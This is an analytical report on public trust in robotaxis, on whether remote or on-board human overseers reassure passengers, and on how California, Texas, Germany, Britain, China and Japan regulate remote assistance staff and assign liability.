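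Other surveys show little sign of a recovery. JD Power's index of comfort with driverless cars and interest in buying them, which runs from 0 to 100, was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with robotaxis declined between 2019 and 2025 in a survey of about 2,000 licensed drivers each summer. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over the same period, so people had not turned against automation in general.

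Some findings are more optimistic. S&P Global Mobility (2025) found a gradual increase in trust among nearly 8,000 people in eight countries, but all of them planned to buy a new car and may be keener on new car technology than the general public. In *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026), Broderick suggested in October that Americans may be becoming more open to the cars.

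### Britain and China

Britons seem to be warier than Americans. When YouGov polled 1,000 British adults in October 2025, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, compared with 53% in its American poll. If price and convenience were equal, 85% of Britons and 78% of Americans would choose a taxi with a human driver.

A year later, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary nationality surveyed, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Their main fear was job losses, according to Jervis in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026). YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable too, but they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

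People in China have been much more positive. In a survey by the law firm Kennedys, 66% of respondents in China were comfortable with the idea of owning a driverless car, compared with 28% in the United States and 26% in the UK, London Loves Business reported. Hong Kong had the lowest figure of all, at 19%, so the difference was not simply between Asia and the West. Kennedys asked respondents to imagine the roads of 2039, so the survey probably dates from around 2019, long before more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan.

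*How Different Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars*, from the chart site Voronoi, also lists China among the more trusting countries, along with India, Pakistan and Brazil. It is a weaker source, and it puts the share of Americans with no trust at all in self-driving cars at 51%, compared with 40% in YouGov's poll.

### Why riders trust the cars more

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be comfortable, but they also counted people who would be only somewhat comfortable.

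Riding in driverless cars may raise trust in them, but people who already trust them are also more likely to ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Younger people, men and people with more education were also more comfortable with the cars in general.

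Self-selection could produce the whole gap, even if riding never changes anyone's mind. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7% of adults had ridden and 72% of those were comfortable, so comfortable riders made up about 5% of all adults and other riders about 2%. Since 25% of all adults were comfortable, about 20% of comfortable people had ridden, compared with under 3% of everyone else. For self-selection alone to explain the gap, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely to ride as others, which is a smaller difference than the one between the two age groups.

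In JD Power's 2023 study of robotaxi users, 47% said they had gained trust during a ride and 51% said they had kept the high trust they already had, according to ITS Digest. These answers depend on memory, and riders who arrived safely may recall having been more nervous than they were.

Seeing the cars regularly may also make people more comfortable with them. JD Power (2024) found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population. But robotaxi companies choose which cities to enter, and their residents may have been more open to the technology before the cars arrived.

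A better study would measure the same people's trust before and after their first ride, so nobody would have to remember how they used to feel. Researchers could also offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group and then compare the two halves' trust. That would separate the effect of riding from existing differences between people who choose to ride and people who don't.

Even if a ride raises trust, that trust may not match how safe the car is. Passengers learn whether the car brakes smoothly and stops in a sensible place, but they learn almost nothing about its risk of a fatal crash. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would almost always deliver its passengers safely.

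There are also too few riders to change national opinion much. If the experience of riding caused the entire 51-point gap in Batur and Pendyala's survey, tripling the share of riders from 7% to 21% would raise comfort among all adults by about seven points.

### How fear and growing ridership fit together

In February 2026, 71% of Pew's respondents said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week that month, and by September it was giving nearly that many in California alone.

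A robotaxi service can be popular even if only a small minority of the public uses it. The 7% of Americans who told Pew they would be very or extremely comfortable represent about 19 million adults. Even if a different person took each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, the riders would equal only 2% of that group.

The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most respondents doubted the safety of driverless ride services and only 5% had recently used one, though 5% of the county's adults is nearly 400,000 people.

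Ridership is also an imperfect measure of trust. Waymo counts rides, so a commuter who takes ten counts as much as ten people who each try the service once. The total can rise because the company adds cars, cuts prices or opens in a new city, even if nobody's opinion changes. Some people may ride out of curiosity or because no other car is available. More than a quarter of the riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey did not say they would feel comfortable riding alone.

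InsideEVs reports that 56% of women in Waymo's service areas were more worried about the safety of driverless technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women outside those areas. A woman who worries more about the driver could choose a robotaxi even if she doesn't much trust the software.

Surveys give different figures for how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found 10% of adults in October 2025, Batur and Pendyala found 7% in early 2026, and Pew found 5%. Growth in ridership can't explain the differences, because the earliest survey has the highest figure.

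Gallup's 10% would be about 27 million people. At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo would give about 21 million rides in a year, and it was smaller before that. Several people can share a ride, but many passengers ride repeatedly. So some of those who said yes had probably been in something else, perhaps a Tesla with driver assistance switched on.

Pew Research Center (2026) reported the lowest figure, perhaps because it specified in its question that it meant "a car that drives itself without a driver". Mistaken answers also affect comparisons between riders and non-riders, since some "riders" may never have been in a driverless car.

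### People who never chose to take part

Passengers can decide not to get into a driverless car, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have to share the road with it. Batur and Pendyala found that 22% of adults would be comfortable walking or cycling near one and 24.5% driving beside one, almost the same as the share who would be comfortable riding in one alone. JD Power (2023) reported that 27% of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had not used the service were comfortable sharing the road with the cars.

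People are more comfortable with driverless trucks carrying goods than with sharing the road with them. The use of self-driving commercial vehicles to transport goods got the highest score in JD Power's 2026 index, at 46 out of 100. Only 16% of respondents were comfortable sharing the road with a fully automated semi-truck.

Some pedestrians may trust the cars too much. About one in five of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and riders were about three times as likely to say so as non-riders. This could be reasonable if the car reliably gives way, but a pedestrian who has learned to trust one company's cars may also trust any other car with sensors on its roof. Uber's test car in Tempe had such sensors, but its software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

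Emergency crews encounter driverless cars at work, but national polls include too few of them to show what they think. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. Their trust in autonomous vehicles averaged 3.3 on a seven-point scale, and only one had ever used a highly automated service. They trusted an autonomous ambulance less for emergency driving than for ordinary trips, and many of their comments expressed anxiety about the technology.

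The study is small and asked about working inside an automated ambulance, not about encountering a robotaxi that is blocking a fire engine. Earlier research that Yamazoe and Yamaguchi review also found relatively low trust among first responders and stressed familiarity, training and standard procedures. During San Francisco's power cut, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. When a robotaxi blocks an emergency crew, the crew's trust may depend less on how well the car drives than on whether someone at the company answers and can get it moved.

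## Whether a human overseer makes people trust the car

Many passengers of automated buses feel safer with an employee aboard, but nobody seems to have shown that a remote assistant reassures passengers of a driverless car. Most of the research concerns small, usually slow shuttle buses with an employee on board who can take over, so the results apply only partly to robotaxis with remote assistants.

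### Riders with an operator aboard

In 2023, a 15-seat automated minibus carried passengers between a business park in Oxfordshire, England, and the nearest railway station, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services* (Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of 115 passengers agreed that they felt safe "because there was a human operator onboard".

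That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The statement combines a feeling with a reason for it, so passengers who felt safe for some other reason had no good way to answer. The same share, 88%, agreed that they felt safe when the bus was going slowly, and 72% when it was going fast. Nobody rode without an operator, so we can't compare how safe passengers felt with and without one. The passengers were also unusually keen on technology, and 63% said they were often among the first to try something new.

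The researchers' 12 interviews help explain why the operator mattered. One passenger said she would feel "a bit nervous" without one. Another was not worried at all, because the operator was handling "all the complicated bits". That passenger was relying on someone who could take the wheel at once, which a remote assistant cannot do.

Operators also reassure people by talking to them. *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles* (Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues, 2020) reports a four-week study of a shuttle at the University of Utah. It draws on 70 survey responses from people who had not yet ridden, 236 from people who had, and video of 19 repeat riders. The operator spent more time talking with riders than doing anything else, and worked to build their trust. Riders who had taken more trips reported better experiences and more confidence that they would reach their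 destination, but the correlations were weak, and the study could not separate the operator's influence from the shuttle's.

*Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* (2022) describes similar work in two German towns, Kelheim and Kronach. One operator asks nervous passengers whether this is their first time on an autonomous bus and, if they say yes, replies "me too". Others explain how the bus works or why it has just stopped, and one operator described this part of the job as being a "psychologist".

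The researchers also gave 40 people an online questionnaire. Asked about the operator's main role, 55% chose informing passengers and 22.5% chose supervising. Having an operator was important to 48% and unimportant to 44%, yet 68% would ride without one and 24% would not. The last four percentages fit 25 respondents better than 40, so probably only 12 people called an operator important and 11 unimportant. Even so, some people evidently value an operator but would ride without one.

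### Riders who saw no operator

For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) took 119 people on 62 shuttle rides around an office campus in Berlin, at an average of 10 km/h. They hid the operator's role by introducing the safety steward as someone taking notes.

The passengers worried little about their own safety, averaging 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.57 for people outside the shuttle. The passengers attributed this to the low speed, the smooth driving and the sheltered campus, among other things. But the researchers had no comparison group that knew about the steward, so they could not measure how much that knowledge would have added to passengers' calm. The disguise may also have failed on some rides, because the steward had to steer around parked bicycles and cars by hand.

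In *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers during Driverless Shuttle*, a team in Salzburg (Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues, 2021) had 16 people ride a shuttle with no steward on board along 150 metres of closed track. Staff in a control room, out of the passengers' sight, monitored the shuttle and could stop it. The passengers knew that someone was supervising the rides and that they had a video and audio link to the control room.

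Each passenger took four rides: one alone, one with an actor playing an annoying passenger, one in an overcrowded shuttle, and one with an unexpected stop. After every ride, all of them said they felt safe or very safe. They still made 45 suggestions for feeling safer, almost half of which concerned contact with the control room. Among suggestions made after the unexpected stop, 73% did.

Passengers mainly wanted contact when something went wrong. All of them would want to reach someone if the shuttle stopped unexpectedly, but only five would call to ask about the route. Luger-Bazinger and colleagues conclude that being able to reach someone easily would make passengers feel significantly safer, but they measured whether passengers expected to feel safer. Every passenger had the support of a control room, and hearing about it beforehand may have prompted some of their suggestions.

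### Aboard, watching, on call or able to take over

An operator aboard the car can watch the road, answer questions, deal with a threatening passenger and take the controls. People's answers to questions about "the operator" in general cannot show which of these tasks reassures them.

Some people want a human overseer. Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *What impressions do users have after a ride in an automated shuttle?*, interviewed 30 people who had ridden another Berlin shuttle, at about 8 km/h with a steward aboard. Six preferred a steward, a control room or an emergency button to an unsupervised shuttle. One would accept a control room where a single person "could control ten shuttles at the same time".

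The 20% figure includes only people who brought up supervision themselves, since none of the main questions were about it. The other 24 people did not reject supervision, so the true share who would prefer it could be much higher.

*How to make people feel safe with AVs* (Hill, 2022) reports on a survey and workshops by D-Risk, a British research project that included the consultancy DG Cities. Participants found it reassuring to have access to a trained person in an emergency, though Hill gives no percentage for this and no sample size. About half of those surveyed thought that annual software checks or independent audits would also improve trust.

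The German researchers asked people what should replace the operator: a remote human assistant, a hologram, a robot or a chatbot. The human and the hologram did best. None of the four could have driven the car, but the researchers deliberately did not tell participants what each could do. One participant liked the human because "it's a real person who is able to react in cases of emergency". Participants may therefore have liked the human partly because they assumed it could do things it could not.

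The table compares these forms of reassurance with what robotaxi companies provide.

| Source of reassurance | Evidence | What robotaxi passengers usually get |
|---|---|---|
| A person aboard | 88% agreement in the survey by Adeel and colleagues; conversation in Utah and Germany | Nobody |
| A person watching | Six of 30 people in Berlin raised supervision or an emergency button | Remote staff who look when the car sends a request |
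| A person to call | Almost half of the suggestions in Salzburg; the D-Risk survey | A support team, by button, app or phone |
| A person who can take over | Interviews in Oxfordshire | Usually nobody; Tesla's staff can drive at up to 10 mph |

The findings about being able to call someone probably apply best to robotaxis, because a passenger in a stopped vehicle needs much the same help over a call in a shuttle or a taxi. That help depends on somebody answering, and during the stoppage in Wuhan, one passenger's calls kept cutting off.

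Findings about an operator aboard apply less well to remote staff. A steward on a shuttle travelling at 10 km/h can stop it almost at once, but a remote assistant cannot prevent a crash at 30 mph. Shuttle passengers may also want protection from strangers, which matters less to someone riding alone in a robotaxi. People who volunteer for a ten-minute trial may also be easier to reassure than the general public.

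### Remote drivers and choice experiments

Surveys about remote driving suggest that some people like having a human in charge, even at a distance. McKinsey's *Remote driving gains traction* compares attitudes to remote and autonomous driving among about 1,500 people surveyed in 2024. Of these, 43% felt safer with remote driving and 34% with autonomous driving. On handling emergencies, 46% had more confidence in remote driving and 35% in autonomous driving. McKinsey's *Remote-driving services* says the respondents to a survey of the same size were car owners, who may not think like people who depend on taxis and buses.

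In Germany, 46% of 1,005 people surveyed aged 16 and over could imagine riding in a car that someone drives from a control centre, according to Euro Security's *Almost half of Germans are open to the idea of remote-controlled vehicles* (2025). heise online's *Remote-controlled cars meet with approval* adds that 47% had not heard of such a service, which means many respondents were reacting to a brief description.

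Both surveys concern remote driving, and someone who prefers a remote driver to an automated driving system might find little reassurance in a remote assistant who cannot steer. Respondents may also not have considered latency, which makes remote driving harder in the emergencies they trusted a remote driver to handle.

In aviation, people's comfort seems to depend on where the pilot is. In a 2014 study by Rice and colleagues, which Nordhoff and colleagues review, people were more comfortable with a pilot on board than with an autopilot or a pilot controlling the aircraft from the ground. A pilot on the ground cannot feel the aircraft move and does not share the passengers' danger, though Nordhoff and colleagues do not say whether either difference influenced people's answers.

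A stated-choice experiment asks people to choose between described trips, which can separate the effect of supervision from that of other features. In *Taking the self-driving bus*, Winter, Wien and colleagues ran one on Dutch public transport with 282 respondents. Respondents generally preferred a regular bus, and they liked the self-driving bus better without surveillance. The shuttle interviews would suggest the opposite. Perhaps respondents disliked being watched themselves, or took the surveillance as a sign that the bus was not ready.

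No published experiment seems to have compared driverless cars that differ only in whether someone watches them remotely. Estimates of how a remote overseer affects trust are therefore largely guesses based on studies of other arrangements.

### When intervention makes people more nervous

When an overseer often has to step in, passengers can see how much the vehicle needs one. One passenger on the Oxfordshire minibus said that a bus with no driver would not have bothered him much if he had never ridden this one. He estimated that the driver had taken over 60% of the time, and said he would now be "slightly more nervous" without one. Another passenger wanted to see more trips with the autonomous-driving light on.

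The passenger's reaction was reasonable. In Kelheim and Kronach, the vehicles spent about half their time in manual mode, so an operator was doing much of the driving. People who trusted the vehicles less after seeing this had a more accurate view of what the vehicles could do. The operator's presence also puzzled or disappointed some riders, including a German passenger who asked, "What is the man doing in there?"

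Abrupt stops have a similar effect. Carriero and colleagues report that riders in Utah who had been through at least one unexpected emergency stop trusted the technology less and were more likely to think that the operator needed to intervene. One of the Berlin interviewees said that before his ride he would probably have agreed to try the shuttle on public roads without a steward, but after it braked sharply his answer was "Rather not!"

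Robotaxi passengers see much less of this. Motional aims to provide remote help so quickly that riders may not notice. Help that goes smoothly doesn't frighten passengers, but it also doesn't show them how often the car needs advice. They are more likely to find out when the help is slow and the car sits in the road, so their impression depends heavily on the worst cases.

### Control as a route to trust

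Theories of trust often treat trust and control as opposites. Trust in Lee and See's sense involves uncertainty, so someone who can fully control a machine doesn't need to trust it. Giving people more control should therefore reduce their need to trust the machine.

People who talk about automated buses often say they would trust them more with a human overseer. *I'm curious, I'm open to it, I test it, I trust it!* (Zoellick, Kluy and colleagues, 2021) reports on four focus groups with 21 employees and students at a Berlin university hospital, held in early 2018 before automated buses began running there. Several participants said more control would increase their trust. One man wanted a person at the wheel, who could look around or chat with passengers as long as he was there if something went wrong. He said "Thank God!" when the interviewer revealed that an operator would ride along during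 the first year.

People were less comfortable with other passengers having control. One woman found it comforting that she could press an emergency button. Another said she would not ride if everybody aboard could press it, because people might stop the bus whenever something upset them.

Zoellick and colleagues suggest that the participants were using "trust" to mean a feeling of comfort, which control and information can increase. That would explain much of the contradiction. It also matters who has the control, because an emergency button lets a passenger rely a little less on the software, while an overseer gives the passenger no control and requires them to trust that the overseer exists, is paying attention and can act.

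Two participants argued about this using aircraft as an example. A man pointed out that passengers can't tell whether anyone is in the cockpit. A woman replied that she knew there was someone "who could intervene in an emergency". He said she didn't know that either, because she couldn't see it, and she insisted that she did.

She had good reason to be confident about airliners, because they carry trained pilots. A robotaxi passenger who reasoned the same way would usually be right to think that a person can answer a call, but wrong to think that someone is watching the road and ready to brake.

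Another participant realised during the discussion that he never thinks about the driver when he sits at the back of an underground train. If robotaxis become as familiar as the underground, passengers may stop caring whether anyone oversees the cars, and beliefs about remote staff may have less influence on who rides.

### What happens when people learn what remote staff do

The study that came closest to testing disclosure measured understanding instead of trust. In *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl asked 49 people to imagine riding in a shuttle that had stopped because a parked car blocked the road. They saw pictures of five versions of the shuttle's display, in random order, and rated how well they understood the shuttle and could predict what it would do.

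The average rating was 2.78 when the display gave no explanation and 3.39 when it showed that the shuttle had detected an obstacle. Adding the message "Sent request to technical assistance" raised it to 3.56, but that increase could be due to chance. Adding the expected delay raised it to 3.86, and adding a list of the next steps in the remote support raised it to 4.13.

Passengers therefore seem to benefit most from learning why the vehicle has stopped. Telling them only that it has requested help adds little, perhaps because they still don't know how long they will wait or what the helper will do. Brandt and colleagues did not test whether better understanding increased trust, and they point out that passengers who don't have to drive might not need to understand a vehicle to trust it.

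No published study seems to have measured what people think of driverless cars before and after learning what remote assistants do. The Senate hearing in February 2026 would have been a good opportunity for such a study, because it drew wide attention to Waymo's remote staff.

Learning what remote staff do could raise or lower people's trust in the cars. People who think each car has its own human watcher might trust the cars less if they learned that it doesn't. People who believe that workers in the Philippines are secretly driving might trust the cars more if they learned that the software drives. Average trust across both groups could stay the same even if many people changed their minds.

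Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could ask people what they think remote staff do, then randomly assign them one of three descriptions of a driverless car: one with no mention of staff, one in which staff "are there to help", and one in which staff answer the car's questions but do not watch it drive. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the reassurance depends on vagueness. Offering everyone a free ride afterwards would show whether the descriptions affected people's willingness to ride as well as the trust they reported.

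### When reassurance is honest

A company can legitimately reassure passengers with a person who lowers their risk or helps them when they are stuck. Waymo's support team, for instance, contacts riders after a collision, so a passenger has good reason to feel calmer because of it. But she would be mistaken to feel calm because she thinks someone is watching for cyclists on her behalf, since no one is doing that.

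One could defend the false belief that a person is watching the car, because it might make some travellers safer. If a robotaxi is safer than the taxi a traveller would otherwise take, and he boards it only because he holds that belief, correcting him might send him back to the more dangerous car. His overall trust in the robotaxi may even be well calibrated by Lee and See's standard, although his reason for it is wrong.

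That defence works only if the car is safer, and a company with a less safe car can benefit from the same belief. If the car stops somewhere dangerous, a passenger who wrongly believes someone is watching may wait for that person to act instead of pressing the help button. And a company that knowingly relies on his mistake is making a decision about risk that he would expect to make himself.

Hiring real watchers would not fully solve the problem, because they would also miss failures, as Uber's safety driver did in Tempe. A company that advertised its watchers without saying how much they miss would still encourage too much trust.

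The hidden-steward study in Berlin also misled its passengers, but they had more protection than they knew. That is easier to justify than leaving people with less protection than they believe they have. The deception could still have made them too confident in the shuttle, because the person taking notes was there to step in when the automation could not handle a situation.

Companies decide what passengers read in the app before a ride. They could explain there that the car drives itself, that staff answer questions the car sends them, that nobody watches the road throughout the trip, and that a passenger who needs a person can press the button. Companies might reply that they never promised a watcher and cannot be responsible for everything people imagine. This is partly fair, since press reports and comparisons with air traffic control have also encouraged the belief that someone is watching.

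## Who is responsible, and what the law requires of remote staff

A Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. If the car had hit a child, the family could have blamed the assistant, the assistant's employer, the company running the robotaxi service, or the maker of the ADS that acted on the answer. Waymo runs its own service and makes its own ADS, but contractors employ many of its assistants. Responsibility could be divided further in trucking, for instance if a haulage firm ran trucks with Aurora's software and Aurora's specialists answered the trucks' requests.

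### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She says the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off, leaving the pilots to work out what was wrong, but much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

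After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber. This partly fits the pattern, since Uber had disabled or restricted the car's emergency braking. But the driver could have braked if she had been watching the road, so she had more control than the people Elish has in mind.

A remote assistant usually sees the scene for only a few seconds and answers a question that the software selected. If the answer is wrong, the log shows who gave it, but finding out why the car needed help and why it accepted the answer takes much more work. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company instantly decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to work. This protects the next car from the same agent's mistakes, but not from an unclear picture or a badly worded question. Interiano wrote that Aurora investigates how an error occurred and may change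 its tools or procedures as a result.

The opposite risk is that nobody answers for the harm. Yoshida, in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, reports Koopman's concern that companies make this more likely by insisting that remote assistants have no role in safety. An injured person can sue for negligence, which requires showing that someone failed to take reasonable care, or for product liability, which usually requires showing that the product was defective. If the assistant has no role in safety, the victim may have to sue over the software. Koopman considers such a case much more expensive and harder to win, and it may be impossible to prove a defect.

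Koopman is right about the cost, but a company's description of a job does not bind a court. American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a record of the Austin car's question and the answer "No" would be strong evidence. Companies are often not liable for a contractor's negligence, so a victim of a contractor's mistake might have to show how much control Waymo had over the work. Waymo's letter would help, since it describes "direct Waymo supervision" of the contractors' staff.

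Lawmakers can prevent some of these disputes by deciding in advance which company is responsible. A 2017 Texas law, for example, made the owner of an ADS the vehicle's operator for the purpose of traffic law, whether or not anyone was aboard. This rule makes the owner responsible for violations such as illegally passing a school bus, but it doesn't determine who must compensate an injured child.

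### California's rules

California DMV's first rules for driverless cars, *Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in 2018, defined a "remote operator" as someone who "engages and monitors" the car. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted what the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called the most significant update since then. The new rules treat remote drivers and remote assistants separately.

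California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the stricter requirements for remote drivers. Each driver needs a state permit and must have held a driving licence for at least three years, with no more than one violation point in that time and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies a driver. The company must explain how it will prevent fatigue. Tesla would need permits for any staff who use its 10 mph driving feature in California. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify, because an agent who uses it makes the car move but cannot steer freely.

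A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request they handle, but no permit. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff rules to cars in commercial service.

The California DMV originally proposed a permit for assistants too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says it dropped the idea after commenters argued that assistants do not perform the driving task. The DMV added that turnover in these jobs may be high, so individual permits would burden the industry unnecessarily. High turnover makes permits more expensive to run, but it is also a reason for someone outside the company to check that new staff are qualified.

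A permit would probably not have prevented the Austin mistake. It would mainly have let the state check assistants' driving records, and a clean record does not show that someone can tell whether a bus's lights are flashing. California's requirement that assistants be certified for each type of request is more relevant. But Waymo described the same practice in its letter a month after the mistake, so it was probably already certifying assistants this way when the mistake happened.

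The licence rule also does little to address Markey's complaint about overseas staff. It requires a "valid driver's license" and a record of where it was issued, but doesn't specify an American one, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines appear to qualify. The rule would apparently exclude the few Motional assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, even if they answered every request correctly.

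California does not limit how many cars one assistant may handle or how long a car may wait for help. A company has to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available. That requirement would have helped in the San Francisco power cut only if someone reading the description beforehand, such as a regulator, had thought to ask what would happen if hundreds of cars met dark traffic lights at once.

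The rules on emergency calls are stricter. Since July 2026, a company applying to test or deploy driverless cars has had to certify that it has a dedicated line for emergency services and enough staff to answer within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must know the car's situation, and remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as the worker directs. The emergency dispatcher's 53-minute wait during the power cut was more than 100 times the new limit. If Waymo had met this standard that evening, emergency crews would have got through to someone much sooner, though that person might still have struggled to move a car stuck in gridlock.

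Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. During the December 2025 blackout, such an instruction could have stopped more robotaxis from driving into the dark streets, but it would have done less for those already stuck there.

California also requires remote assistants to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its lane. This goes beyond the advice the companies describe, but the rules do not require assistants to watch the road for reasons to stop the car. The company must continuously monitor the status of the vehicle and its communication link, which can reveal that a car has stalled but not that it is about to hit a cyclist.

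### What California's regulators learn

Companies must tell the DMV some of what they refused to tell Markey. A company's safety case, which gives the argument and evidence that its cars are acceptably safe, must state the average and maximum latency between a driverless car and its remote assistants. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey neither figure. The company must also describe what triggers a request for assistance and how long responses take. The rules set no limit on latency, so their main benefit is letting someone outside the company check whether its system is designed for the delays it actually has.

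An application to deploy driverless cars must include the miles they have driven, copies of their federal crash reports, and records of immobilised cars and certain braking events. It does not have to include how often the cars requested help or how often assistants gave wrong answers. The San Francisco stoppages would probably appear in these records, but the Austin mistake would not, because the car neither crashed nor got stuck.

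Police observations could fill part of that gap. According to Inside Global Tech, since July 2026 officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. A notice about a school bus could prompt the DMV to request the remote assistance log. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the agency can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or locations, so it can act without suspending the whole service.

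### Other states and countries

The table compares the main requirements elsewhere with California's.

| Place | Must a person be available? | Who qualifies | Where they may work | Cars per person | Records and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, for emergency calls and help to passengers | Licensed, trained assistants; remote drivers also need a permit | No limit on location | No fixed limit | Miles, crashes, braking events, immobilised cars, latency |
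| Texas | Yes, a contact for emergency services | No specific qualification | No limit on location | No fixed limit | On-board camera |
| Germany | Yes, a "technical supervisor" | Technical qualification, driving licence and training | Away from the car | No fixed limit | Human approvals, commands sent to the car, latency |
| United Kingdom | Yes, through a licensed operator | Detailed rules to follow | Detailed rules to follow | Detailed rules to follow | Safety information the regulator requires |
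| China (2023 guidelines) | Yes | Transport qualification and training | Remotely, if the city agrees | Three, since relaxed | Vehicle data from before a crash |
| Japan | Yes, a designated supervisor | Training by the operator | In the car or at a remote monitoring station | No fixed limit | Crashes, to the police |

Texas regulates remote staff least. Its new law took effect in late May 2026 and requires operators to have state authorisation, which the state can restrict, suspend or revoke, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The public can also file complaints with the state's motor vehicle department. An earlier law might have helped in Austin, where the school district could have taken the 19 documented violations to a regulator that could restrict the service, instead of depending on Waymo to agree to its request.

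Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres the car proposes and switch off the ADS. The supervisor must respond to the car's signals but doesn't have to watch it drive, and the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the connection fails. The job is therefore much like that of an American remote assistant, but with higher entry requirements. An engineering background may help a supervisor understand a fault message, though it would be little help in judging a school bus's lights.

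Germany's record-keeping rules are more useful. The vehicle's keeper has to store how many manoeuvres the supervisor approved and when, the commands sent to the car, and connection data such as latency. The federal motor vehicle authority can demand these records. They include the kind of figures on human help that the American companies withheld from Markey.

A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, as a five-year trial. It treats the person driving remotely as the vehicle's driver. That makes responsibility clear, but it may create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes, because a remote driver could be blamed for a collision that a poor connection made hard to avoid.

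Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility mainly on companies. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives. If nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Under an earlier law, the insurer generally pays the victim of a crash that an automated car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The child's family in the Austin example would not have to work out whether the assistant, the contractor or the software was to blame before receiving compensation.

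The British government still has to write many of the detailed rules. Responding to an official call for evidence, the law firm Stewarts argued that remote assistants should be medically and cognitively fit and have regular breaks, with clear rules on their liability. It compared them with air traffic controllers, who need medical certification. The comparison suits someone who must watch continuously, but it may go too far for someone who answers occasional questions and can log out when tired.

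The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle using protected terms if the government has not authorised it as self-driving, or to confuse customers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. This could apply to a name like "Full Self-Driving" on a car that needs constant supervision. It would not obviously stop the operator of an authorised robotaxi from implying that a person is watching every ride. Other offences cover false or withheld safety information, and a company could face prosecution if, like Cruise, it left out of a report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

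United Nations rules leave most of these choices to individual countries. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but a 2022 amendment treats that requirement as met when an automated driving system complies with technical and national rules. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, assumes a person in the driver's seat who can take over on request, so it has little bearing on remote staff.

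Japan requires the operator of a driverless service to appoint a supervisor, in the car or at a remote monitoring station. After a crash, the supervisor has specific duties, such as alerting the emergency services. A clear duty like this would have helped in Wuhan, where stranded passengers struggled to reach anyone at Apollo Go.

China's transport ministry regulated staffing most directly. Its 2023 guidelines for driverless taxis required at least one remote safety officer for every three cars, though regulators later relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for its fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, instead of 70. Covering those posts around the clock would have taken about 4,200 full-time workers.

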